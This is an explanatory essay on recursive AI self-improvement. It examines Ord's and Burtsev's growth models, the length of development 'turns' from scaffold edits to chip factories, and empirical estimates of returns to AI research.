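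Singular growth isn't necessarily more dangerous than non-singular growth, which can be much faster for a long time. Suppose that capability starts at 1 in both examples and the first turn takes a month. In the non-singular example, capability passes 10⁶⁰⁰ after little more than two months. In the singular example, it takes about 100 months to reach infinity, and seven weeks before then it has risen by only about 415. Whether growth is singular depends on what happens after infinitely many turns, which no real system will complete. The theorem is more useful for showing that the infinities in simpler models come from assuming that the length of a turn falls to zero.

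A minimum turn length also allows super-exponential growth without a singularity, which earlier work had mostly overlooked. Super-exponential growth is growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, and in the usual equation with a power *p*, all such growth is singular. More general continuous equations allow a narrow exception, which includes Moravec's logarithmic case. Ord thinks this exception could arise if each AI researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Once turns have a minimum length, super-exponential growth without a singularity is the normal outcome whenever each turn yields a larger percentage gain than the last.

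Suppose that an AI system improves by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after that. Ord points out that monthly growth rates can keep rising by ten percentage points forever without producing a singularity, although an observer using the usual equation would take this pattern as a sign that capability was heading for infinity. Twelve months of it would still multiply capability by about 310, compared with 3.14 for a steady 10% a month.

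Ord obtains the same result from a differential equation with a fixed delay, in which the speed of progress depends on capability some months earlier. Over any period no longer than the delay, the past capability levels that determine progress are already settled and finite, so capability can rise only by a finite amount. The same reasoning then applies to each later period.

Under the strict definition that Cunningham and colleagues use, an intelligence explosion requires infinite capability. A loop whose turns have a fixed minimum length therefore cannot produce one, even if it fits a century of progress into a month.

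### From shrinking turns to a steady pace

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers can bring the length of a turn arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are very short. An AI agent might take seconds to rewrite the software that manages its own work, for example. But such loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, and he expects them to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. Loops that change more of the system take longer, and each probably has some minimum length.

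If turns have a minimum length, growth might pass through four phases. Before the explosion, human researchers produce steady exponential growth. As AI takes over more of the work, turns get shorter and the growth rate climbs, making growth super-exponential. Once turns reach their minimum length, growth becomes exponential again, but much faster than before. Finally, capability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

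An example with invented numbers shows how these phases fit together. Suppose that every turn raises capability by 25%, the first turn takes six months, and each later turn is 10% shorter than the one before. With no minimum length, the turns add up to 60 months, so capability becomes infinite after five years. If no turn can be shorter than a month, the turns shrink for about four and a quarter years, while the yearly growth factor rises from 1.6 to nearly 15. After that, both stay constant. The two cases are identical until nine months before the supposed singularity, so growth figures from the first four years could not by themselves show which case applies.

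The sequence depends on the percentage gain per turn not shrinking. If each turn adds a fixed amount of capability, progress will be linear once turns reach their minimum length. Growth could also slow before then. Ord treats the phases as a plausible path and does not put dates on them.

Developers partly control how far and how fast turns shrink. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch ...* (2025) considers the months it takes to train each new model. It starts from a rough estimate that, once AI does all the research, the pace of software progress doubles after about five doublings of software efficiency. That estimate leaves out training time. To double the pace of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the length of the training run, which they can do by using one further doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation. The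 pace then doubles after every six doublings instead of five, so progress still accelerates, but the acceleration takes about 20% longer.

The delay is much more serious if full automation arrives suddenly, while training runs are still long. Forethought also built a simple spreadsheet model in which algorithms improve about ten times as fast as in early 2025. If the first training run takes 100 days, retraining roughly triples the time that capability takes to reach infinity in the model, in one case from about 5 months to 16. If the first run takes 30 days, retraining roughly doubles that time. Forethought concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish in under ten months if training runs last about three months when it begins.

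That conclusion does not apply to improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools or more efficient ways to run a finished model, which could take effect much sooner. Halving the computation also won't halve the time unless developers can divide the work among enough chips. Forethought's calculation supports the idea that turns will shrink for a while, but it does not show that they can shrink without limit, as the singularity in its spreadsheet would require.

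Faster turns could be dangerous even without a singularity or any lasting acceleration. Ord gives the example of progress that follows the same path at ten times its former speed, so that a decade's worth of improvement arrives every year. For a company, trailing the leader by six months would then be equivalent to trailing by five years at the old pace. Regulators and safety researchers would have a tenth of the time to respond to each new level of capability, unless AI sped up their work as well. A tenfold speed-up is the least dramatic change in the shape of growth that Ord considers, but he thinks it would bring many of the same dangers as an explosion.

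### Burtsev's limit on amplification

Ord's theorem concerns the whole future path of capability. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) asks whether, if a system becomes slightly better than it would otherwise have been, that advantage grows or fades over the following turns.

An improvement has two opposing effects in his model. It makes AI more useful for research, which raises the pace of later progress, but it also uses up some of the easier discoveries, which lowers it. Burtsev compares the two effects in a reproduction number, named after the one in epidemiology:

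*R* = recursive gain × share carried through ÷ rate at which research gets harder

The recursive gain is how much a small improvement could raise research productivity if nothing got in the way. The share carried through is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next system after testing, safety checks and training. Suppose one unit of improvement could make research 3% more productive, half of that gain is carried through, and the same unit makes further discoveries 1% harder. Then *R* is 3 × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 1.5. An advantage grows if *R* is above 1 and fades if it is below.

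*R* does not measure the gain in capability per turn. A system with *R* below 1 can still progress quickly because its developers keep adding people and chips, and progress in a system with *R* slightly above 1 may at first look ordinary. In Burtsev's basic model, extra effort cannot turn a fading advantage into a growing one, because developers who double the pace of research benefit from improvements twice as fast but also use up the easy discoveries twice as fast.

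The time it takes for an improvement to return as better research does not affect the threshold either. Cunningham and colleagues derive a closely related threshold from equations with no delay at all. The delay affects how fast an advantage can grow once *R* is above 1. Burtsev shows that, as research effort increases, the growth rate of the advantage approaches

ln *R* ÷ delay

and cannot exceed it. This is the basic relation between gain and generation time again, with *R* in place of the gain. However much work a company does in the meantime, an improvement cannot reproduce itself until it has gone all the way round.

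With *R* at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the maximum growth rate is 0.81 per year, so an advantage doubles about every ten months at best. Halving the company's delay to three months allows the advantage to double about every five months. The next table applies Burtsev's equation to several levels of effort, with *R* still at 1.5. Effort is measured by how quickly the resulting progress makes further research harder, and the lowest level is set at 1 per year.

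| Research effort | Doubling time of the advantage, six-month delay | Doubling time of the advantage, three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 months | 23 months |
| 10 | 12 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 10.5 months | 5.3 months |
| Limit | 10.3 months | 5.1 months |

At the lowest level of effort, halving the delay makes only a modest difference, and a company would do better to expand its research. At the highest level, ten times more effort would achieve almost nothing, while halving the delay nearly doubles the speed. Yudkowsky's recursivity therefore matters most for a well-resourced developer whose AI already contributes a lot to research, and may matter little for one that is short of research capacity.

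Other limits may restrict growth before this one does. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Trammell (2026) argues that some research steps have to follow one another, so adding AI researchers cannot always speed up the work. If the tools for dividing up the work improve only slowly, automation could raise the growth rate once without making it keep rising indefinitely. The outcome would be much like Ord's fast exponential, though the cause is different.

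An advantage can stop growing. Burtsev assumes that research becomes harder without limit as a given approach to AI nears exhaustion, so *R* eventually falls below 1. The system keeps what it has already gained. A new approach could open up easier discoveries and push *R* above 1 again, which would produce several bursts of self-amplifying progress with slower periods between them.

Burtsev also simulates full paths of capability growth, with a fixed delay of half a year. He marks two points on his capability scale, human-level AI and AI far beyond it. Without recursive feedback, the model takes 24 years to reach the first point and another 72 to reach the second. With the strongest feedback he tries, it reaches the first in 4.5 years and the second less than half a year later.

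That last interval is shorter than the delay. Improvements made before the first marker were still taking effect, and they carried the system past the second before anything discovered at human level could contribute. A slow turn therefore does not guarantee a slow takeoff. The delay limits how often gains can compound, but a single turn can produce a large gain if the feedback is strong enough.

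Burtsev chose the baseline to match surveys in which experts expected human-level AI around 2050, and he picked the feedback strengths to illustrate different outcomes, so these dates are not forecasts. His model depends on the recursive gain and the rate at which AI research gets harder, and nobody has measured either in the form it requires.

### What a single delay leaves out

A real AI company runs many loops at once. A faster program for running models may help researchers within days, while a new chip design takes years to reach a data centre. Averaging these delays into a single number can give the wrong growth rate, because the short loops compound many times before the long ones finish once. *Are epidemic growth rates more informative than reproduction numbers?* explains that an epidemic's growth rate depends strongly on how generation times vary around their average, and gives a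 formula for one common pattern. If *R* is again 1.5 and the average delay is six months, the advantage doubles in 10.3 months at best when every delay is exactly six months. It can double in 8.3 months when the delays follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones.

Each of Ord's discrete turns also finishes before the next begins. AI developers can overlap turns by looking for better algorithms while the next model is still in training. Overlap lets a company release models more often, but it doesn't shorten the time between discovering a particular improvement and using it in later research. The interval between releases could therefore be shorter than the generation time.

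Models of this kind usually treat gain and delay as separate quantities, but a developer may have to trade one against the other, for instance when choosing whether to test an idea at small scale for a week or at large scale for three months. More careful testing lengthens the turn but may raise *R* by increasing the share of improvements that carry over to the next system. If tests that lengthen the delay from four months to six also raise *R* from 1.2 to 1.5, the maximum growth rate rises from 0.55 to 0.81 per year despite the longer delay.

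Each model also describes capability with a single number, which may have a ceiling and may rise to infinity on one scale while barely moving on another. None of these papers estimates the length of a turn from what AI developers do. Burtsev describes his figure of six months only as a plausible interval. His limit on growth is inversely proportional to that figure, so the limit would triple if a turn really took two months and fall to a quarter if it took two years.

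## How long a turn takes in AI development

Turns in AI development take anything from seconds to decades. An agent can rewrite its own instructions in seconds, while training a large model takes months. Ord says that designing a successor to extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest patterns on today's chips, takes decades. The shortest turns generally change the least. New instructions may help an agent make better use of its model, but they don't change the model or the chips it runs on.

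Experiments in self-improvement also differ in what they improve. Some improve the system that does the improving, so the next turn starts with a better improver. Others improve only something around that system, such as a product, a smaller model or a data centre. These gains can still help later research, but less directly, for example by freeing computing power.

### Scaffolds and prompts

A scaffold, or harness, is the software that turns a language model into an agent by giving it instructions, tools and a memory. In one turn of this loop, an agent changes part of its scaffold, tries the new version on a set of tasks, and keeps the change if the results are better. Writing the change may take seconds, but testing it usually takes longer because the agent has to attempt many tasks to tell a small difference in its score from chance.

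*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that edits its own code. The name comes from the Gödel Machine, a hypothetical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Useful proofs of this are infeasible for real software, so the newer system relies on tests. In each round it picks some agents from an archive and has them modify themselves. It adds promising new agents to the archive and discards the rest. Because the archive keeps more than the current best agent, the search can return to an older one that turns out to be a better starting point.

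Here the output does improve the system that produces it. Modifying an agent is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at modifying itself. But the agent can change only its own code, not the underlying language model or the procedure that maintains the archive and picks the parents.

According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent and Hyperagents can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a software problem, so a turn can fit inside a single task. The survey also covers the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by the record of a clade, an agent together with its descendants. An agent that scores well today may produce poor successors, so a clade's record is a better measure for a self-improving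 system than one test score, but it takes several turns to collect.

A newer case shows how such a loop can level off. *Sports Agent* (2026) describes a deployed system that answers questions about sports data. Its developers produced 30 successive versions of its harness, refining the prompts and skills each time based on a diagnosis of recent failures, and scored every version on the same test. The score rose from 78.2 for the first version to 89.5 for the nineteenth. The next eleven versions brought no further gain, and the last scored 89.0. The plateau may come partly from the test, since a fixed test leaves less room for improvement as scores rise. The loop also improved the system's answers more than it improved the process of refining the system, because getting better at answering questions about sports doesn't make a system much better at rewriting prompts.

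These results fit Ord's expectation that a loop which leaves the model unchanged will soon run out of improvements. EURISKO also ran out of improvements in the 1980s, although today's agents start with much more knowledge. Better scaffolds are still useful because a developer can give them to every copy of an agent at once.

### Training code and kernels

Loops that speed up code are nearly as quick, because timing the code shows whether it improved. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent that runs many loops of this kind. Two Gemini models propose programs, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one to supply better ideas. Automatic tests score the programs, which then go into a database that the models draw on for the next round of proposals.

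A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. Gemini uses one to multiply large matrices, and AlphaEvolve made it 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. This implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

Google DeepMind says AlphaEvolve has helped train the models it runs on, so its output did become its input. The search for a faster kernel took days, while expert engineers would have needed weeks. But the saving could help AlphaEvolve only through a later Gemini model, and in 2025 that took months. If every turn took three months and cut training time by 1%, halving the training time would take about 17 years. AlphaEvolve works on many parts of the system, so its total effect is larger than the effect of this one kernel.

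AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. Google had been using the rule for more than a year by May 2025. The recovered computing power can be used for other work immediately, without retraining, but AlphaEvolve's own models stay the same.

An Anthropic test shows how quickly models are getting better at such work. With each release, the company gives the new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold by April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up.

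Much of the difference between 52-fold and Google's 1% is probably due to the starting point. Experts had already tuned Gemini's kernel, and AlphaEvolve was changing only one component. Anthropic's test begins with code that evidently leaves a lot of room for improvement. The 52-fold figure measures Claude's skill at optimising code and doesn't mean the next Claude will train 52 times as fast.

Karpathy's autoresearch experiment, described earlier, is another loop through training code. There too, the agent improved a separate small model, not the model it runs on.

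### Post-training

Developers can also improve a model through post-training, which is further training after the long initial run. In each turn, they prepare tasks and ways to grade them, train the model, check the result and put the new version to work. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the delay for fine-tuning and similar work at days to months. This is the shortest loop that changes the model itself, and if the new version then does AI research, the training has directly improved the system doing that research.

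Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) suggest in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that repeated post-training might be a way around long training runs, but they consider it unclear how far this can go. One possible limit, according to Ord, is that performance may level off on tasks whose answers a program cannot check. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, as in mathematics and coding.

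Testing research ideas is also slower than testing scaffolds. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) notes that self-modifying agents can get quick feedback by, for example, running a piece of code, whereas measuring a single proposal for developing a language model takes a full training run. The paper's method trains a language model on the gains that another model predicts, and uses a small number of real runs to keep the predictions accurate. Good predictions could shorten the turn considerably, but errors could misdirect the search until the next real run exposed them.

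A quick result on small models may also fail to carry over to large ones. In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of work split among parallel agents and about $18,000 of computing power. But the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic uses in its products, so the share of the gain carried through, in Burtsev's terms, was small.

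### Training a new model

Pre-training is the long initial training run that produces a new model from scratch. Before it starts, researchers use smaller experiments to choose the design, the data and the training method. Afterwards, they post-train the model, test it and start using it. Chan and colleagues say pre-training can take three months or more for the largest models, and they consider it the most significant step in AI research that simply takes time.

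In July 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that training time for the largest language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year. It studied 38 models from after 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Developers had a good reason to accept longer runs, since they get more computation out of the same chips. Longer runs have contributed about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018.

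There is a limit to how long a run is worth making. Suppose that a developer wants the best possible model by a certain date. Starting earlier allows more computation, but it also means using older algorithms and chips. If algorithms and chips together improve at a rate *g*, and the developer has to settle on both at the start, the value of a run of length *T* is proportional to

*T* × e^(−*gT*)

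which is highest when *T* = 1 ÷ *g*. Epoch AI's estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and the performance of chips for their price 1.35-fold. Together that makes about fourfold, so *g* is ln 4.05, or 1.40 per year, and the best length is 8.6 months. Epoch AI gives the same figure, with a range of roughly 6 to 14 months, and expected training runs to reach the limit around 2027.

If AI sped up research, algorithms would improve faster and a long training run would be out of date sooner, so developers would have a reason to shorten it. Under the formula, the best length would fall to about six weeks if algorithms became twice as efficient every month. Training runs have lengthened so far while algorithms were improving at an ordinary pace, so the trend is weak evidence against shorter runs during an intelligence explosion.

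New models have appeared at shorter intervals than these training times might suggest. In March 2025, Forethought put the gap between frontier models at one to two years. Anthropic's best model was Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Mythos Preview was in use by spring 2026, and the company published a safety report on Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. According to the documents that Chan and colleagues cite, OpenAI published a description of GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and a safety report on GPT-6 Astra in September.

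The gaps of two to five months between models may differ from the length of a turn, because developers can train several models at once and some new versions may come from further post-training on an older base. If the largest runs take three months or more and two large models appear two months apart, either their training overlapped or at least one of them did not need a full run.

Overlapping training runs do little to shorten the generation time. Suppose a company starts a three-month run every three months, and its researchers discover a better algorithm at a random moment. On average, the algorithm waits a month and a half for the next run to begin, and that run takes three months, so the total delay is four and a half months. If the company starts a three-month run every month instead, new models appear three times as often, but the average delay falls only to three and a half months.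 Adding more overlapping runs cannot bring the delay below three months. Post-training and testing add to these delays.

Public release dates can also mislead, because the company's own researchers may get a model first. According to a reader's comment on *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, OpenAI previewed o1 about 12 weeks before its full release and o3 about 17 weeks before. Anthropic's charts mark internal access to Mythos Preview separately from its release but don't give the time between them. In March 2026, Anthropic was already asking its research staff how much more they produced with that model.

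Chan and colleagues say that developers can use improved systems in research almost immediately after finishing them. They also suggest that governments consider requiring outside evaluations before a company deploys a model internally. This would lengthen the turn, giving people time to find problems before the model helps build its successor.

### Whether retraining would block an explosion

Automating research may not speed up the whole cycle very much if training runs still take months. Suppose a new generation takes 12 months of research followed by three months of training. AI that made the research ten times as fast would shorten the cycle from 15 months to 4.2, making it only about 3.6 times as fast. Training would then take up most of the cycle, and further gains in research speed could save at most another 1.2 months.

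The researcher Tom Davidson considered this objection in the 2025 analysis for Forethought described earlier. He answered that developers can use one extra doubling of software efficiency to shorten training, which matters little if they already need about five doublings to double the pace of research. In a much more explosive scenario, where a single doubling of efficiency would double the pace, retraining raises the requirement to two. The need to retrain therefore matters most in the scenarios that would otherwise be the fastest.

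His spreadsheet model shows the same pattern. Under one extreme set of assumptions, capability would reach infinity in 1.3 months if new algorithms took effect instantly. Retraining extends this to 4.6 months if the first run takes 100 days, and to 3.2 months if it takes 30. Retraining lengthens the slower scenarios by similar proportions, but they would take many months even without it.

In the spreadsheet, the developer keeps training the existing model rather than retraining from scratch. The developer uses half of the available computing power for this training and the other half to search for better algorithms. As the algorithms improve, each additional unit of training counts for more. Progress is slow at first because the new training is small compared with the 100 days of training before it. After 60 days, the model's total effective training has grown only 1.6-fold, but after 200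 days it has grown about 13-fold.

In this set-up, a model can help before it finishes training, and all the developer's earlier training still contributes. That may be realistic for many improvements, but a new architecture might require training from scratch, and the earlier training would then help only indirectly. Forethought mentions that another researcher, Ege Erdil, made a version of the spreadsheet in which developers must start again each time.

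Davidson's analysis also treats research and training as consecutive steps, although researchers can work on the next model while the current one trains. This makes the estimated delay too long, as does leaving out improvements that need no retraining. The assumption that developers can always divide a training run among enough chips may make the estimate too short.

Competition could also discourage shorter training runs. A developer that uses a twofold efficiency gain to train in half the time gets a model no more capable than before, while a rival can use the same gain to train a better one. According to Epoch AI's formula, short runs become worthwhile once progress is fast enough, but early on, developers may well keep choosing the more capable model.

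Davidson's main conclusion, that retraining slows the loop without stopping it, seems right. It is less clear how much retraining would slow the loop in practice. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, say there is no direct evidence on how much long training runs and similar steps slow progress. Ord suggests requiring frontier companies to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and for reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These figures would help settle the question, since much of the disagreement is about quantities the companies can measure.

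### Chips, factories and data centres

Everything described so far happens in software. AI could also improve the chips it runs on or help make more of them, and Forethought treats these as two further loops with longer delays. It compares all three loops using effective compute, which counts a doubling of software efficiency as equal to a doubling of computing power. Its rough estimates are as follows.

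| Loop | What has to happen before a gain returns | Delay | Possible growth in effective compute before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Train a new model or post-train the current one | About 3 months for a new model, much less for post-training | 10¹²-fold |
| Chip technology | Fit the new technology into factories and print a stock of chips | Many months | 10⁶-fold |
| Chip production | Build new chip factories | Years | 10⁵-fold with energy captured on Earth |

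Software appears to be both the quickest loop and the one with the most room to improve. This is consistent with the trade-off between speed and reach, because the software figure covers only the efficiency of training, and those gains arrive through new training runs, the slow end of the software loop. The figure is also very uncertain. Forethought estimates that the first AI to match top human experts will need about 10⁵ times as much computation to train as a human brain uses to learn, and then adds a further factor of 10⁷ for improvements beyond the brain.

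The software loop will probably also be the first that AI can run without people, since all of the work is digital and AI companies can collect data on their own researchers. Forethought expects developers to concentrate on the improvements with the shortest delays and move on to slower ones as the quick ones run out. Even if AI took over chip research at the same time as software research, most of the early progress would come from software. If new chips took 18 months to arrive, a software loop with three-month turns would complete six turns in that time.

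AI already contributes to chip design. By 2025, the AI agent AlphaEvolve had proposed removing unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's Tensor Processing Units, the chips Google designs for AI. The saving was modest, and software that engineers use later in the design process found it independently. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the agent has since become a regular tool for designing the next generation of these chips. The agent also took two days to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a chip's fast memory, work that had previously taken people months.

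These examples show that AI can shorten only a small part of a hardware turn by thinking faster. In May 2025, Google DeepMind wrote that AlphaEvolve's circuit was going into an upcoming chip. A year later, it was still describing an AlphaEvolve circuit as part of a next-generation chip. If this is the same circuit, the search for a better design was a small part of the wait. Once the chips are running, they will speed up all the models that use them, including those behind AlphaEvolve, but the added computing power won't make AlphaEvolve itself more intelligent.

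New factories take longer still. A chip factory needs buildings, specialised machines and reliable supplies of power and materials, and Forethought puts the delay at years. AI could find quicker ways to build and equip factories, and robots could eventually do much of the construction, which might make the physical loop far shorter than it is now. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* points out that a fruit fly, which contains both a brain and a sort of miniature robot, can reproduce in about a week. This suggests that no law of physics requires the loop to take years, though it doesn't show how to build a chip factory faster.

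Construction can also slow down as projects get bigger. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that every tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year to the time between planning it and having it. OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of computing power at the time, and the amount was growing about 2.2-fold a year. Growth at that rate would lead to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but the longer lead times would delay it until around 2035.

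The same estimate applies less directly to individual training runs. A company can give a larger share of its existing chips to one run, so its largest model may keep growing quickly for a while after growth in the company's total computing power slows. But this leaves less computing power for experiments and for running AI researchers.

### Revenue spent on computing power

The slowest loop already working at a large scale is the economic one, in which money brought in by one model helps pay for the next. A full turn takes at least as long as obtaining the computing power and training the new model, so it is unlikely to take much less than a year when the developer has to wait for new data centres.

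The gain per turn can make up for some of this delay. 80,000 Hours estimates that frontier AI companies increase their computing power three- to fourfold a year while their revenue grows four- to fivefold. At the midpoints of those ranges, revenue per unit of computing power rises nearly 30% a year. AI chip production was also doubling roughly every year. In a more speculative example, a chip that costs about $2 an hour to run does the work of a human professional and earns $20, or even $200, an hour. A company could then pay for a lot of new hardware with one chip's income.

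These growth rates do not show that revenue caused the growth in computing power. AI companies have also raised hundreds of billions of dollars from investors, who can pay for chips before the models that will use them have earned anything. Outside investment shortens the loop but makes it depend on what investors expect. If they expect too much, construction may outpace revenue for a few years and then slow abruptly.

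The loop through money affects more of the system than any other loop, because revenue can buy researchers, data, chips and electricity. AI developers also have the least control over this loop, since they depend on customers, chip factories and power companies to complete each turn.

A single company can sometimes avoid the wait for new hardware by outbidding others for existing chips, and it might then have more computing power within weeks. The AI industry as a whole gains no computing power from this, and the company that lost the bidding will have to run fewer experiments.

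## Whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder

Self-improvement can slow to a stop even when each round is quick, if each round yields less than the one before. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, called this the problem of "returns on cognitive reinvestment". A developer uses computing power or better algorithms to produce thinking, then uses that thinking to build a larger, faster or better-designed mind. The return is how much better the new mind is at repeating this process.

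Yudkowsky set out three positions, using the reactor number *k* as a metaphor. In the first, *k* is below 1 and the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance, so an AI that invests work *w* in itself may get back only log *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the return is 6.908. Reinvesting it raises the return to 6.915, where it stays to three decimal places after a further round. In such a world people could build a machine as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, but it would hardly be worthwhile, because the easy discoveries would be gone and millions of von Neumanns would accomplish only logarithmically more than one.

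If *k* is slightly above 1, the result is "combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades as clever people reinvest what they discover. On this view, which Yudkowsky loosely attributed to Hanson, replacing human minds with AI changes little, because no single AI would contribute more than a tiny part of all progress in computer science. If *k* is well above 1, the result is an explosion, which Yudkowsky supported with his 2008 arguments about hominid brains and minds that can redesign themselves.

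Yudkowsky's "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" proposed that each side of the debate write down its curve of returns, so that historical evidence could rule some of them out. Economists already had a candidate for such a curve.

### The research equation

Charles Jones published the equation in 1995 to describe technology in a whole economy. Ord traces several recent models of recursive self-improvement back to it:

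d*A*/d*t* = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(1−β)

Here *A* is the quality of the software, usually its efficiency, so doubling *A* halves the computing power needed for the same performance. *L* is research labour, and δ is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to more labour. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or get in one another's way. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a constant number of researchers improves the software by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, they add the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the software's current level.

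Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = δ × *L*^λ × *A*^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, this rate falls as *A* rises. It holds steady only if labour grows fast enough for *L*^λ to rise in proportion to *A*^β. In Jones's model, population growth supplies the extra labour.

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, *C*. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Substituting this into the growth rate gives

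growth rate = δ × *C*^λ × *A*^(λ−β)

As in Burtsev's model, better software now has two opposing effects on the pace of research. Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.72. Each doubling of *A* doubles the workforce, which by itself would double the pace. It also makes the remaining ideas harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^0.72, or 1.65. The pace therefore rises by 21% with each doubling. If β were 1.2, it would fall by 13%.

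Progress therefore accelerates when the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are greater than 1. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and if *r* is below 1, the growth rate declines.

The ratio *r* is also easier to measure than λ and β separately. While growth is steady, λ times the growth rate of labour equals β times the growth rate of software quality, so *r* is the growth rate of software quality divided by that of labour. If software quality doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles, *r* is 1, and if it quadruples, *r* is 2.

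Ord uses *r* for a different quantity, the whole exponent on *A* after the substitution, 1 + λ − β. This is the power *p* of the continuous models described earlier. Both versions of *r* pass 1 at the same point, but elsewhere they can differ a lot. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, the returns to research are 2 and Ord's exponent is 1.25.

### What chips show about harder ideas

The best-known evidence that ideas get harder to find comes from outside AI. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) treats growth as the number of researchers multiplied by the productivity of each. It found that across a range of industries, products and firms, research effort was rising substantially while research productivity was falling sharply. Doubling the density of a computer chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. According to The Register's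 *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), research productivity in semiconductors has fallen by about 6.8% a year.

This shows that β is above 0 for chips, but not that *r* is below 1. Density that doubles every two years grows at a continuous rate of about 35% a year, while the research effort behind it grew by only about 7% a year, a ratio of roughly 5. Chan and colleagues caution that Bloom and colleagues measured effort in money, which buys equipment as well as labour, so the ratio for labour alone would be lower. Chip progress still did not accelerate on its own, because a high *r* produces acceleration only when the output becomes research labour.

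Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* on the same research objects to the word "harder". After 25 doublings, the next one adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did, so it is not surprising that it takes more people. The objection is fair if absolute density matters, but percentages are the better measure for an AI feedback loop, because a more efficient program expands the automated workforce by a percentage.

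### Estimates for AI software

Ho and Whitfill made one of the fuller attempts to measure *r* for AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), an essay for Epoch AI covering computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research inputs by the number of papers published in each field every year (Chan and colleagues describe this as a count of unique authors). They measured outputs using existing estimates of how quickly software had become more efficient. These estimates give only an average rate for each field, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume steady progress. They then fitted the research equation by Bayesian inference, using fairly uninformative priors.

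The central estimates of *r* lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The uncertainty is large, and only the 90% interval for language models lies entirely above 1.

Eth and Davidson (2025) had made a similar calculation in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, comparing how quickly software efficiency doubled in several domains with how quickly research inputs grew. Davidson and Houlden (2025) had estimated *r* from computer vision, and Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) from computer chess.

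The newest estimate, from Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), mainly measures how fast AI becomes cheaper to run rather than cheaper to train. Tadepalli combined four estimates of efficiency growth, giving half the weight to the price of running models, and got a continuous rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold. Staff at frontier AI companies grew at a continuous rate of 0.86 a year, or about 2.4-fold. Dividing the efficiency rate by the staff rate gives an *r* of 1.07. Tadepalli also ran simulations that varied the inputs within their plausible ranges, and *r* was above 1 in 56% of them.

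| Estimate | Field | Central value of *r* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several domains | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Above 1 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
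| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but this is weaker support than it seems, because the studies share data and methods. The chess estimate is the only one below 1, and it has the best record of outputs, because engine ratings show progress over time whereas the other fields have only an average. But work on chess programs is much less like today's AI research than work on language models is.

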